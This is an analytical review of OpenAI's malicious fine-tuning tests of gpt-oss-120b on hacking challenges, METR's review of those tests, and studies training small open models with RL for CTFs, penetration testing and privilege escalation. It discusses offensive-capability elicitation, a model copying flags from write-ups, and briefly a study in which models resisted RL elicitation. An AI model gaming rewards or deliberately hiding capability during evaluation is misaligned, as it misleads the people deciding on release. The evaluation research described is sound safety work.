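OpenAI trained a second copy of gpt-oss-120b on hacking exercises, but it improved very little. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with the same seven-figure computing budget as in the biology run. Their concern in biology was help to novices, but in cybersecurity they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and run more operations at once. These attackers would need a model that can carry out real operations by itself, which is much more than a coding assistant does.

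The researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High in cybersecurity. They used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests. They did not run the cybersecurity tests on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. The results are therefore evidence of how capable gpt-oss was, but not of whether its release gave attackers something other open models lacked.

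### The training and test tasks

The training tasks were CTF challenges from public competitions. An OpenAI security expert had sorted most of them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. The model trained on 264 challenges from the first two levels and an unsorted group. They covered cryptography, web applications, digital forensics and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. According to OpenAI's model card, each collegiate challenge needs at least two linked steps and cannot be solved by copying a textbook example.

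The model had a web browser and worked in a container, an isolated software environment, with a command line and common security tools. In each attempt, it alternated between reasoning, entering commands and reading the output.

A model that practises on the same 264 challenges for long enough may learn those particular challenges instead of general skills. To guard against this, the researchers used early stopping, deciding when to end the run by testing the model during training on Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges outside the training set. They had first removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other sets. Cybench was no longer an independent test once its scores helped decide when training stopped, so they kept the professional challenges for the final measurement.

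The other final test was a set of five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The medium one imitates an online shop, and the model has to move between several machines and combine several weaknesses. The easy ones need either one difficult technique with few steps or several simple techniques in sequence. On each range, OpenAI can give the model no help, a rough plan as a hint, or part of the solution code. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs.

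### Keeping the model from looking up flags

A flag is a convenient basis for a reward because it is easy to check and a model is very unlikely to guess it. A confident, well-written answer gets no reward if the string is wrong, so this reward is much harder to get through style than a rubric reward.

People who solve public challenges often publish write-ups, which may contain the flag. A model with a browser could find a write-up, copy the flag and get full reward. RL would then make the model more likely to search for write-ups, and its score would rise without any gain in hacking skill.

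To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search the web for every domain that hosted a challenge's solution or source code. The researchers repeated the search a few times and blocked all the domains it found. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag, and pages containing its name unless the name was a generic security term. They saw no cases of the model cheating with its browser.

A blocklist can't remove solutions that a model memorized in earlier training. The training text of gpt-oss runs to June 2024, so it may include solutions to some of the older challenges. Memorized solutions would probably raise the scores both before and after the extra training, so they would distort the estimate of the model's overall skill more than the estimate of its improvement.

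### Scores on the professional challenges

The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional CTFs, but its score was within the original's confidence interval. It still scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. The card describes a test set of just over 100 challenges across all levels, so a three-point gap on the professional ones may be a difference of only a few challenges.

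The intervals are less informative than they look. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each CTF and reports pass@12 (at least one success in 12 attempts). Wallace and colleagues calculated each interval by resampling the attempts at each challenge many times, recalculating pass@12, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles. They call this a 95% interval, but the range between those percentiles covers the middle 90%. It also reflects only random variation between attempts, and a different selection of professional challenges might have changed the scores by more.

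The researchers warn that their method can produce skewed intervals. For example, suppose one of the 16 attempts at a challenge succeeded. A random 12 of those 16 include the success 12/16 = 75% of the time. But resampling puts each attempt back after drawing it, so some attempts appear more than once and others are left out. The chance that 12 such draws include the success is 1 − (15/16)^12, or about 54%. The intervals therefore tend to be too low for challenges that the model rarely solves, where a small improvement would matter most.

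Pass@12 is also better at detecting improvement on hard challenges than on those the model already solves fairly often, where it has little room to rise. If training raises the success rate on a hard challenge from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@12 rises from about 11% to 46%. The small gain on professional CTFs is therefore fairly good evidence that training enabled the model to solve few new challenges. It is weaker evidence about reliability, which RL often improves and which matters to an attacker who gets only one try.

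### Zero on the cyber ranges

No model, including o3, solved any of the five ranges without help. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved any range even with hints. The hints gave the models a rough plan, so whether they helped indicates whether the models mainly lacked planning or couldn't carry out the steps.

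OpenAI makes 30 attempts at each range, and failing all of them also leaves some uncertainty about the model's true success rate. If the true rate on a range were 9.5%, the model would still fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. If the ranges are similar enough to pool, the total is no successes in 150 attempts, which makes a success rate above about 2% unlikely.

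A score of zero can also hide progress. Suppose a range has five steps and the model has a 40% chance of completing each one, so it completes the whole range about 1% of the time. If training raised the chance to 50% per step, the model would complete the whole range about 3% of the time and would still have a 39% chance of failing all 30 attempts. Counting completed steps would have revealed a change like this. The all-or-nothing scores can support the claim that gpt-oss could not complete such an operation by itself, but they can't show how close it came or whether training brought it closer.

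### Why the training helped so little

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the biology run to removing refusals and adding a browser, neither of which helped much in the cybersecurity run. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so anti-refusal training could not uncover any skill that refusals had hidden.

Browsing rarely helped. The researchers had an AI model classify the trained model's attempts. According to this classification, gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped with the challenge only 4% of the time. If the 4% refers to all attempts, browsing was useful in about 15% of the attempts that used it (4/26), so the model may have been right to browse so little.

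The blocklist may have made browsing look less useful than it would be to an attacker. OpenAI blocked every page on a domain that hosted a write-up, and some of those pages may have been general explanations of the same technique, which an attacker could still read. But testing with an open browser would have overstated the benefit by much more, because a real target has no published solution.

Most of the model's failures came from weak general agent skill, meaning the ability to work through a long task with tools, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits on commands and wasted time on slow ones. It made mistakes with its tools, such as parsing errors. It abandoned promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed the answer. On the ranges, it didn't make full use of the hints.

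gpt-oss had already had extensive training in these general skills. OpenAI had used RL methods similar to those for o3, on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and had taught the model to use a browser, run Python code and call other software. Wallace and colleagues therefore think it unsurprising that a further run on security exercises added little. They applied the same reasoning to AI research skills, the third category that OpenAI tracks, and did no malicious fine-tuning there at all.

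The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the result. An attempt that ends in a guess gets no reward, so RL on CTFs should discourage early guessing, at least on challenges that the model sometimes solves. Yet the model still had these habits after training. The habits may be hard to change, or too few of the 264 challenges may have produced both successes and failures for RL to compare. The success rates on the training challenges would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

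### Imitating a stronger model and choosing between steps

Besides RL, OpenAI tried SFT, selecting among possible next steps, and repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Four points matters when the gap to o3 was only three, but the intervals are so wide that gains of this size are hard to tell from noise.

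For SFT, the researchers ran an internal model, a precursor to o3, on the high school and unsorted challenges and kept only the successful attempts. They then trained gpt-oss to imitate these attempts, but it didn't improve.

A common problem with this method is that the examples come from a different model and contain phrasing and reasoning that gpt-oss would rarely produce. Training on them may teach gpt-oss to copy the other model's style and may disrupt behavior that already worked. The researchers tried to reduce the mismatch by having gpt-oss reword each message before training on it, but this didn't improve the score either.

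The SFT test was narrower than the RL run. It left out the collegiate challenges and kept only successful attempts, so the examples probably came mostly from the easier challenges. The teacher model was an early relative of a model that beat gpt-oss by just a few points, so gpt-oss may not have had much to learn from it. An attacker could look for a better teacher, or have experts write examples for the challenges that models fail. The result shows that one cheap form of imitation failed. The paper doesn't report the cost of either run, so readers can't tell which method achieves more for the same money.

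The next method needed no training. At each step, the researchers asked the model for several possible next commands and then had it choose the best one. OpenAI added this test after outside reviewers recommended stronger setups, but the method improved performance only slightly. The model often gave up on good approaches, so it probably also chose badly between promising commands and dead ends.

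### The estimate of 367 tries

Real attackers can also keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated the pass@k curve for the professional challenges and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of them. The limit of four points can't apply to this many tries.

A target of 75% was ambitious at the time. GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in the same month as gpt-oss, scored 27% on a CTF exercise, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That exercise may have used different challenges.

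The curve follows this formula, with pass@k as a percentage:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate of a single try, and α describes how much repeated tries resemble one another. If α is 1, the tries are independent and the formula is the usual one for the probability of at least one success. If α is 0.5, then k^α is the square root of k, so 100 tries are worth only 10 independent ones. A value below 1 makes sense for a model that tends to repeat its mistakes.

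The researchers call the estimate naive, and small changes to α can change it greatly. They don't publish their fitted values of p and α, but p = 7% and α = 0.5 happen to give almost the same estimate, about 365 tries. The table below keeps p at 7% and varies α slightly.

| α | pass@12 | Tries needed to solve 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19.9% | about 700 |
| 0.50 | 22.2% | about 365 |
| 0.55 | 24.8% | about 210 |

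The three versions differ by less than five points at 12 tries, which could easily be noise, but the estimated number of tries needed to reach 75% varies more than threefold. If OpenAI fitted the curve to its usual 16 tries per challenge, the estimate also extrapolates to about 23 times as many tries as the data cover.

The formula also assumes that the score would approach 100% if the model kept trying. But some challenges may need knowledge or skills that the model doesn't have, and it would fail those however often it tried. If it could never solve 40% of the challenges, its score would level off at 60% and never reach 75%.

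The paper is also unclear about the target. One caption puts professional human performance at 50% and says that reaching it would take hundreds of tries, but the main text says there was no human baseline. The formula gives a lower number than the caption. If 75% takes 367 tries, then 50% takes 367 × 2^(−1/α), which is about 184 if tries are independent and fewer if they resemble one another (about 92 if α is 0.5). An attacker satisfied with solving half of the challenges would therefore need considerably fewer than 367 tries.

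The consequences of each failed attempt for the attacker matter more than the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group working privately may be able to make hundreds of attempts, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between tries. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* argues that this is unrealistic in cybersecurity, because an attacker can check whether an attempt worked and use the result to improve the agent. In its experiments, 8 hours on an H100 chip, or $16 at a rental price of $2 an hour, substantially improved an agent on InterCode CTF, another set of hacking exercises. The agent and the test were different, so gpt-oss may not have had the same room to improve, but the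 result suggests that a curve that assumes no learning can overestimate the number of tries a capable attacker would need.

### Whether a small gain means little hidden capability

A small gain from malicious fine-tuning could mean that the model had little additional capability, or that the training was too weak to elicit more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's capability.

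The training set was small. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of real zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The exercises also stopped at collegiate level and were self-contained, so the model got no practice at linking many steps across a network. Its failure on the ranges is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve by training on ranges directly.

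The model also had simple tools, a terminal and a browser, and a single copy of it had to plan, keep notes and carry out every step. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found that agents do better when one part of the system tracks progress and hands tasks to others. Many of the failures involved time limits, tool errors or giving up early, and an attacker could fix some of these with ordinary programming, for instance by stopping slow commands automatically or making the model continue when it tries to guess. OpenAI's model card says the CTF scores are probably lower bounds for this reason.

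The best argument for OpenAI's position is that gpt-oss had already been through RL. If it already used most of its ability when working with tools, a good test should find only a small gain from further training. But this also limits what we can learn from the gain, since a model can gain little either because it is weak or because earlier training has already made it strong. The final scores are better evidence of danger because we can interpret them without knowing why further training helped so little. In August 2025 they were low, with the trained model scoring below o3 on professional CTFs and solving no range unaided.

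How much training helps also depends heavily on what it teaches. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models from the same family after different kinds of further training and finds that training on coding made some models much worse at CTF challenges and others clearly better, depending on whether the material taught the security reasoning that the challenges needed. OpenAI's single RL recipe is therefore a small sample of what attackers might try, even though its engineers were probably more skilled than most attackers.

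OpenAI could have made the result easier to interpret by running a control experiment that used the same 264 challenges to train a model with much less earlier RL. A large improvement would have shown that the training worked and that gpt-oss had little left to gain from it, while another small improvement would have suggested a problem with the training. Some smaller open models have improved after training on hacking exercises, but the tasks and methods were different, so those results can't replace this control.

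If gpt-oss was held back mainly by weak general agent skills, a newer open model could be much better at hacking without any extra security training. Later evidence fits this view. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity, and Axios reports that the company linked recent gains to models working by themselves for longer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute also saw cyberattack skills emerging increasingly as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. A low score for gpt-oss after security training therefore offers little reassurance about a later open model that is a better agent from the start.

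## METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its malicious fine-tuning method. In October 2025, eleven weeks after the release, METR published an account of what it had recommended and how OpenAI had responded.

### The limits of the review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions after this review, but at OpenAI's request it did remove one reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The reference was in a passage about how OpenAI decides that a model has High capability, the one urgent point that METR considers unresolved. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers can't find out what changed in the paper on that point.

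OpenAI would consider only recommendations for stronger elicitation or additional tests. They had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. A laboratory trial with novices would have taken far too long.

Before OpenAI ran the experiment on gpt-oss, METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through malicious fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, the reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. METR later read the published gpt-oss results. It did not assess gpt-oss overall or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked it to judge whether the reasons for the High threshold were clear, not whether they were valid.

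### The 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Its own count of what OpenAI implemented is as follows:

| Type of recommendation | All | Implemented | High-urgency | High-urgency implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

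METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, one more than in this table. The extra one is probably the request for clear High criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR lists as only partly addressed.

According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. The three urgent ones it turned down presumably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its own.

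### What OpenAI changed

The most important changes were to ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests METR mentions on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had overestimated performance, then retested all the models. OpenAI also reran o3 with websites blocked to make the comparison consistent.

METR also wanted the training to include tasks more like ProtocolQA. Otherwise, a low score might have meant only that the model hadn't practised such tasks. OpenAI added practice at finding errors in protocols, but the trained model still scored far below the experts. This makes the low score better evidence of a real weakness, although the training material was limited.

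Another of METR's urgent requests was for OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after training and to specify which failures came from refusal rather than inability. OpenAI added scores for a version of gpt-oss with only anti-refusal training, which show how much of the gain came from the model refusing less. METR counted the request as implemented, although the published charts compare total scores and don't label individual failures.

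Two other urgent requests led to smaller changes. METR wanted to see how biology and cybersecurity scores changed with more computing time, and it credits OpenAI with providing a chart of this for one test. The paper also includes such a curve for the professional hacking challenges. METR also asked what OpenAI assumed about attackers with few resources. OpenAI described its assumed attacker, who has a seven-figure computing budget. This gives a useful upper limit, since a poorer attacker should achieve less, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve with a few thousand dollars.

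### The unpublished thresholds

METR's remaining urgent request was that OpenAI set clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. The rating matters because OpenAI deploys a High model only after sufficiently reducing its risks. Many of OpenAI's safeguards stop working once other people have the weights, so a High rating would have made releasing gpt-oss very hard to justify.

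OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, and OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Preregistering a threshold means recording it before the test, so that nobody can change it after seeing the scores. As of October 2025, OpenAI had not told METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

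In its model card, OpenAI gives expert baselines and calls the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", but it doesn't explain how the results combine to determine the rating. The trained gpt-oss far exceeded the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response and fell short on both protocol tests. On Tacit Knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus, so it passed either one or two of OpenAI's four main tests, depending on which of those baselines is used. The model was clearly below High if that rating requires passing all four tests, but if two are enough, the choice of baseline on Tacit Knowledge could decide the rating.

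The weight given to ProtocolQA matters for the same reason. One reviewer urged OpenAI to drop it from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because it gave a safety signal no other test did. o3 fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA but beat them on the other three tests METR mentions. It also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI added that test only during this review.

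Readers can't check how close gpt-oss came to the High threshold, whether OpenAI set its thresholds before it saw the results, or whether OpenAI held o3 and gpt-oss to the same standard.

OpenAI has good reason to leave room for judgement. A mechanical rule based on Gryphon Free Response, for example, would have been misleading, because every model that answered far outscored the experts. But OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still explain why it gives some results less weight. METR acknowledges that fixed thresholds are awkward when developers add new tests, and suggests updating the thresholds regularly and showing them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Other companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company it covers below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

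### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests but less sure of the conclusion. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in biology at about 25%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

Greenblatt's doubts began with o3. In a June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he put the chance that o3, with good elicitation, was above the equivalent threshold at perhaps 35%. o3 had outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and he knew of no public test that ruled out substantial help with weapons. To him, gpt-oss seemed nearly as capable as o3, and he saw no sign that filtering its training text had lowered its biology scores.

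If Greenblatt is right to doubt o3's rating, OpenAI's main comparison is much less reassuring, because a model weaker than o3 could still be High. Both of his percentages are personal judgements. The later laboratory trial with novices somewhat supports OpenAI's position, but it was too small to settle the question.

Greenblatt still thought that the release would do more good than harm. In his June post, he guessed that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a severe pandemic. He put the increase at somewhat more than 0.1% a year for pandemics like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total assumes a larger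 increase or worse pandemics.

Greenblatt weighs this against the help that open models give to safety researchers outside the big companies, and their effect on public awareness of AI. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so he values even a small reduction highly. He accepts that the deaths would probably not be worth it if he expected society to handle such risks well.

A low score could also mislead if the model resisted the training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist RL elicitation could do so, including on biosecurity tasks.

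### Comparison models and richer attackers

OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the training it gave gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reply that they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model, and that most differences in the setup favored gpt-oss. If another model still outscored gpt-oss, that model was probably more capable.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of how much gpt-oss adds. If the same training would also have improved DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, gpt-oss added less than the scores suggest, but open models were already more dangerous than the comparison shows.

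The scores also don't account for the cost of running or retraining a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, as Mowshowitz points out. An attacker who can't afford to run or retrain Kimi K2 might be able to afford gpt-oss-120b, even if the two score the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how easy the models are to fine-tune and use, which could make one model riskier than another with similar scores.

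METR also points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider groups with more resources than the assumed attacker, including groups that mean no harm. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's answer is mostly that its definition of the attacker excludes such groups. A company that can afford major retraining could start from a stronger open model instead, which would reduce gpt-oss's role, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

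### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it was only slightly more dangerous than other open models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this added risk marginal risk and distinguishes it from absolute risk, which is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, but it depends on the baseline, which might be human performance, the technology of an earlier year, or rival models.

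There is a strong argument for judging open-weight models by marginal risk, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally useful one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to evaluate openness. OpenAI also did more than most developers to compare its model with what was already available. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

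Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose developers may release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, a gap that could easily be noise. Starting from the trained gpt-oss's 28.2% on ProtocolQA, the ninth such release could pass the expert baseline of 54%, even though no single step looked important. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk could rise undetected in this way. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow.

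OpenAI at first used mainly DeepSeek R1 as the baseline for gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI then cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. That was a fair description of what attackers could download by August. The change in baseline also shows how one developer's release can make another's easier to justify within weeks.

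*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to gpt-oss. He says it was too small an improvement over existing open models to stop the release, and that this process "can then repeat". But he accepts that matching a danger someone else has already created doesn't make things much worse.

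Wallace and colleagues share the concern, and write that developers should consider absolute risk too, because open models could reach High or Critical through a series of releases without any obvious jump. OpenAI's safeguard against this is the High threshold. Its baseline in biology is fixed at 2021, so new open models should not shift it. Mowshowitz thinks combining an absolute limit with a relative one is the right rule, provided OpenAI would have withheld gpt-oss if it had failed. But outsiders can't confirm that the absolute limit is staying in place unless OpenAI publishes which test results would count as crossing it.

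## Small open models trained on hacking exercises

OpenAI's cybersecurity training run barely improved gpt-oss, but other groups have reported large gains from using RL to train much smaller open-weight models on hacking exercises. One of these models went from solving one test task to eight, and another more than doubled its success rate. The smaller models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, compared with roughly 120 billion for the model OpenAI trained.

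If gains like these are typical, a low score for a released model is weak evidence of how capable attackers could make it. Whether this inference holds depends on what the small models learned and how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

### Generated cryptography challenges

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They wrote a program that generates CTF challenges, each with a flag protected by weak or misused encryption. It covers 50 kinds of challenge and randomises the details, so it can produce an almost unlimited supply. They used 5,000 challenges for training and kept another 50 for testing, which they had checked by hand.

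The model could write and run Python code. It earned the largest reward for finding the flag and smaller ones for calling its tool correctly, running code without errors and putting its answer in the right format. The smaller rewards added up to 80% of the reward for finding the flag. In early experiments with harder challenges, the model rarely found a flag and collected the smaller rewards instead, so the researchers trained it only on easy challenges.

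After training, the model solved 88% to 90% of easy challenges at least once in eight attempts, depending on whether its training had included hints. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's text gives a starting score of 35%, while its tables imply 10%. The untrained model scored 10% on challenges of all difficulties, so the tables may compare its score on a mixed test with the trained model's score on an easy one. If so, the gain was about 53 points, not 78. The researchers also place the trained model above GPT-4.1 (34%) and just behind o3 (92%), but those two scores are for the mixed test, while the trained model's is for the easy one.

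The model also remained unreliable. During training, the share of single attempts that found the flag rose from about 10% to 30%. The version trained without hints solved only 24% of the easy challenges in at least five of its eight attempts, and the other versions solved 14%.

Some of the improvement was in basic tool use. Before training, the model often wrote working code and then made up an answer without waiting for the output. The share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly early in training, and the share of answers in the right format quickly rose from 40% to nearly 80%. The success rate rose more gradually and kept rising to the end, so the model probably learned more than how to use its tools.

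Muzsai and colleagues also gave the model two tests that their program had not generated. The first was picoCTF, a set of 120 challenges from six areas of security, 95 of which come with files that the model could not handle well. Two versions of the training raised pass@8 from about 7% to 18%, but the third raised it by only one percentage point.

The other test has 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. One version improved from 4% to 19%, and the other two did not improve. Even 19% is oddly low. If a question has eight options and one right answer, random guessing has about a 66% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts (1 − (7/8)^8). The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, so the gain may come more from handling an unfamiliar format than from better knowledge of cryptography.

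The training ran on a single data-centre GPU. The paper gives no dollar cost and no confidence intervals.

### Pentest-R1

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They started with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model related to DeepSeek R1, and trained it with RL in two stages.

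The first stage used more than 500 published walkthroughs, in which people explain step by step how they solved a practice exercise. At each step, the model proposed the next command without running it and received a higher reward the more closely its command matched the person's. In the second stage, the model worked on live CTF challenges. It received a reward for finding the flag, a small reward for each command that ran successfully, and a penalty for commands that failed.

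The tests were AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 professional-level challenges. The table shows how many tasks each version solved at least once in three attempts, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of the model | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
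| RL on the walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| RL on live challenges only | 3 | 4 |
| Both RL stages | 8 | 6 |

On AutoPenBench, the model solved two more tasks after either RL stage alone and seven more after both. One plausible reason is that the walkthroughs gave the model enough skill to sometimes succeed on live challenges, which the second stage could then reinforce.

These are small numbers. If the trained model could still solve every task the original solved, the seven extra AutoPenBench tasks are seven changes in the same direction. That would happen only about 1.6% of the time if training made no difference, so the gain is probably real. The figure for the three extra Cybench tasks is 25%, so that gain could easily be chance. Neither figure accounts for differences between training runs, and the paper reports one result for each version.

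AutoPenBench also records the share of intermediate steps a model completes. This share rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%, while the number of completed tasks rose from one to eight. Training may have mainly helped the model finish tasks it could already partly do. But the step counts are an imperfect guide, because a model can reach the goal without completing every listed step.

Kong and colleagues compare their model with several closed ones. On AutoPenBench, it scored between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, differing from each by only one task. On Cybench, it tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15%.

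Both tests come from different collections than the training exercises, so they are better evidence of transfer than new exercises from the same generator would be. But the walkthroughs cover popular practice sites, and the paper doesn't describe a check for overlap with the test tasks. The researchers used two H100 chips and didn't state a cost.

### Linux privilege escalation

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, controlled the overlap between training and test tasks much more carefully. They studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer gains full control of it. They trained Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on simulated Linux machines. Ten generators each planted a different type of well-known weakness and varied details such as names, passwords and file locations.

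The test was an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios. Ten involve types of weakness covered in training, but the researchers kept the scenarios' specific details out of the training material and scanned it to check. The eleventh has no close match in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. The researchers left the twelfth scenario's type of weakness out of training entirely to see whether skill would transfer to it.

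To earn the main reward, the model had to read a secret from a file that only an administrator could open. The secret changed with every attempt, so memorising it was useless. The final version of the training added a small bonus for speed.

The researchers first used SFT on successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open-weight model, then used RL. They tested each version ten times on each scenario, for 120 attempts in total, and allowed 20 rounds per attempt. A round is one reply from the model and any commands it contains.

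| Version of the model | Successful attempts out of 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 4B | 49 | 40.8% |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2% |
| After SFT and RL | 112 | 93.3% |

SFT added 38 points and RL added another 14. Of the 17 extra successes after RL, 11 were in two scenarios that the SFT version understood but often failed to finish within 20 rounds. RL therefore seems to have helped partly by making the model quicker and more thorough. The study did not test RL without SFT.

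The trained model beat larger open models without such training, including Gemma 4 31B (80.8%) and Qwen3 14B (51.7%). DeepSeek V4 Flash, which supplied the training examples, scored 99.2%, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%. But with only five rounds, the trained model outscored Claude 78.3% to 66.7%. In earlier work on the same benchmark, a professional penetration tester solved about 75% of the scenarios, but under different limits on time and tools.

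Normann and colleagues estimate that the two final training runs cost $121, excluding the cost of collecting the examples, trying other settings and testing. Each success costs about a fifth of a cent with the trained model and 83 times as much with Claude.

The measured gain also depends on the instructions the untrained model receives. In a separate check with detailed instructions, the untrained model scored 42.1% and the trained model 90.0%, a gain of 48 points. With minimal instructions, they scored 21.7% and 88.3%, a gain of 67 points. A tester who writes poor instructions for the untrained model will credit training with improvements that a better prompt could have achieved.

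Success on newly generated machines peaked fairly early in RL and then fell, although success on the training machines stayed high. In one version, the researchers rewarded the model for using fewer rounds. Its success rate on new machines rose from 76% before RL to a peak of 90%, then fell to 75% by the end. This model often tried familiar attacks before it had seen any evidence that they would work. A tester who looked only at the end of that run would have concluded that RL added nothing. Each score during RL comes from 100 attempts, so differences of a few points may be noise.

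### Reproducing flaws in real software

Some 2026 studies train models with RL on flaws in real programs. In vulnerability reproduction, a model receives a program and a description of a known flaw, and has to create an input that triggers it. Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company that develops open-weight models, published *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It is the most useful of these studies for this question because it gives scores before and after each stage of training.

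In one experiment, Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The original model reproduced 5.7% of the flaws in a held-out test. SFT on examples from Xiaomi's own models raised this to 31.3%, and RL on about 1,000 reproduction tasks raised it to 47.0%. During RL, a program rewarded the model when it triggered the right kind of flaw in the right part of the software. The SFT examples also covered programming, office work and visual design, so the gain from SFT may not come only from the security examples.

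The test has the same mix of tasks as the training set, so it shows that the model got better at reproducing vulnerabilities but not whether it got better at hacking in general. Xiaomi does not give the cost of this experiment.

Xiaomi's larger models offer some evidence about transfer. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reproduces 94.0% of the flaws in CyberGym, a large public benchmark, compared with 40.0% for its predecessor. The two models differ in much more than RL, so the increase doesn't measure what RL contributed. Security tasks also made up only 4% of the tasks in the RL run, which cost $2.6 million.

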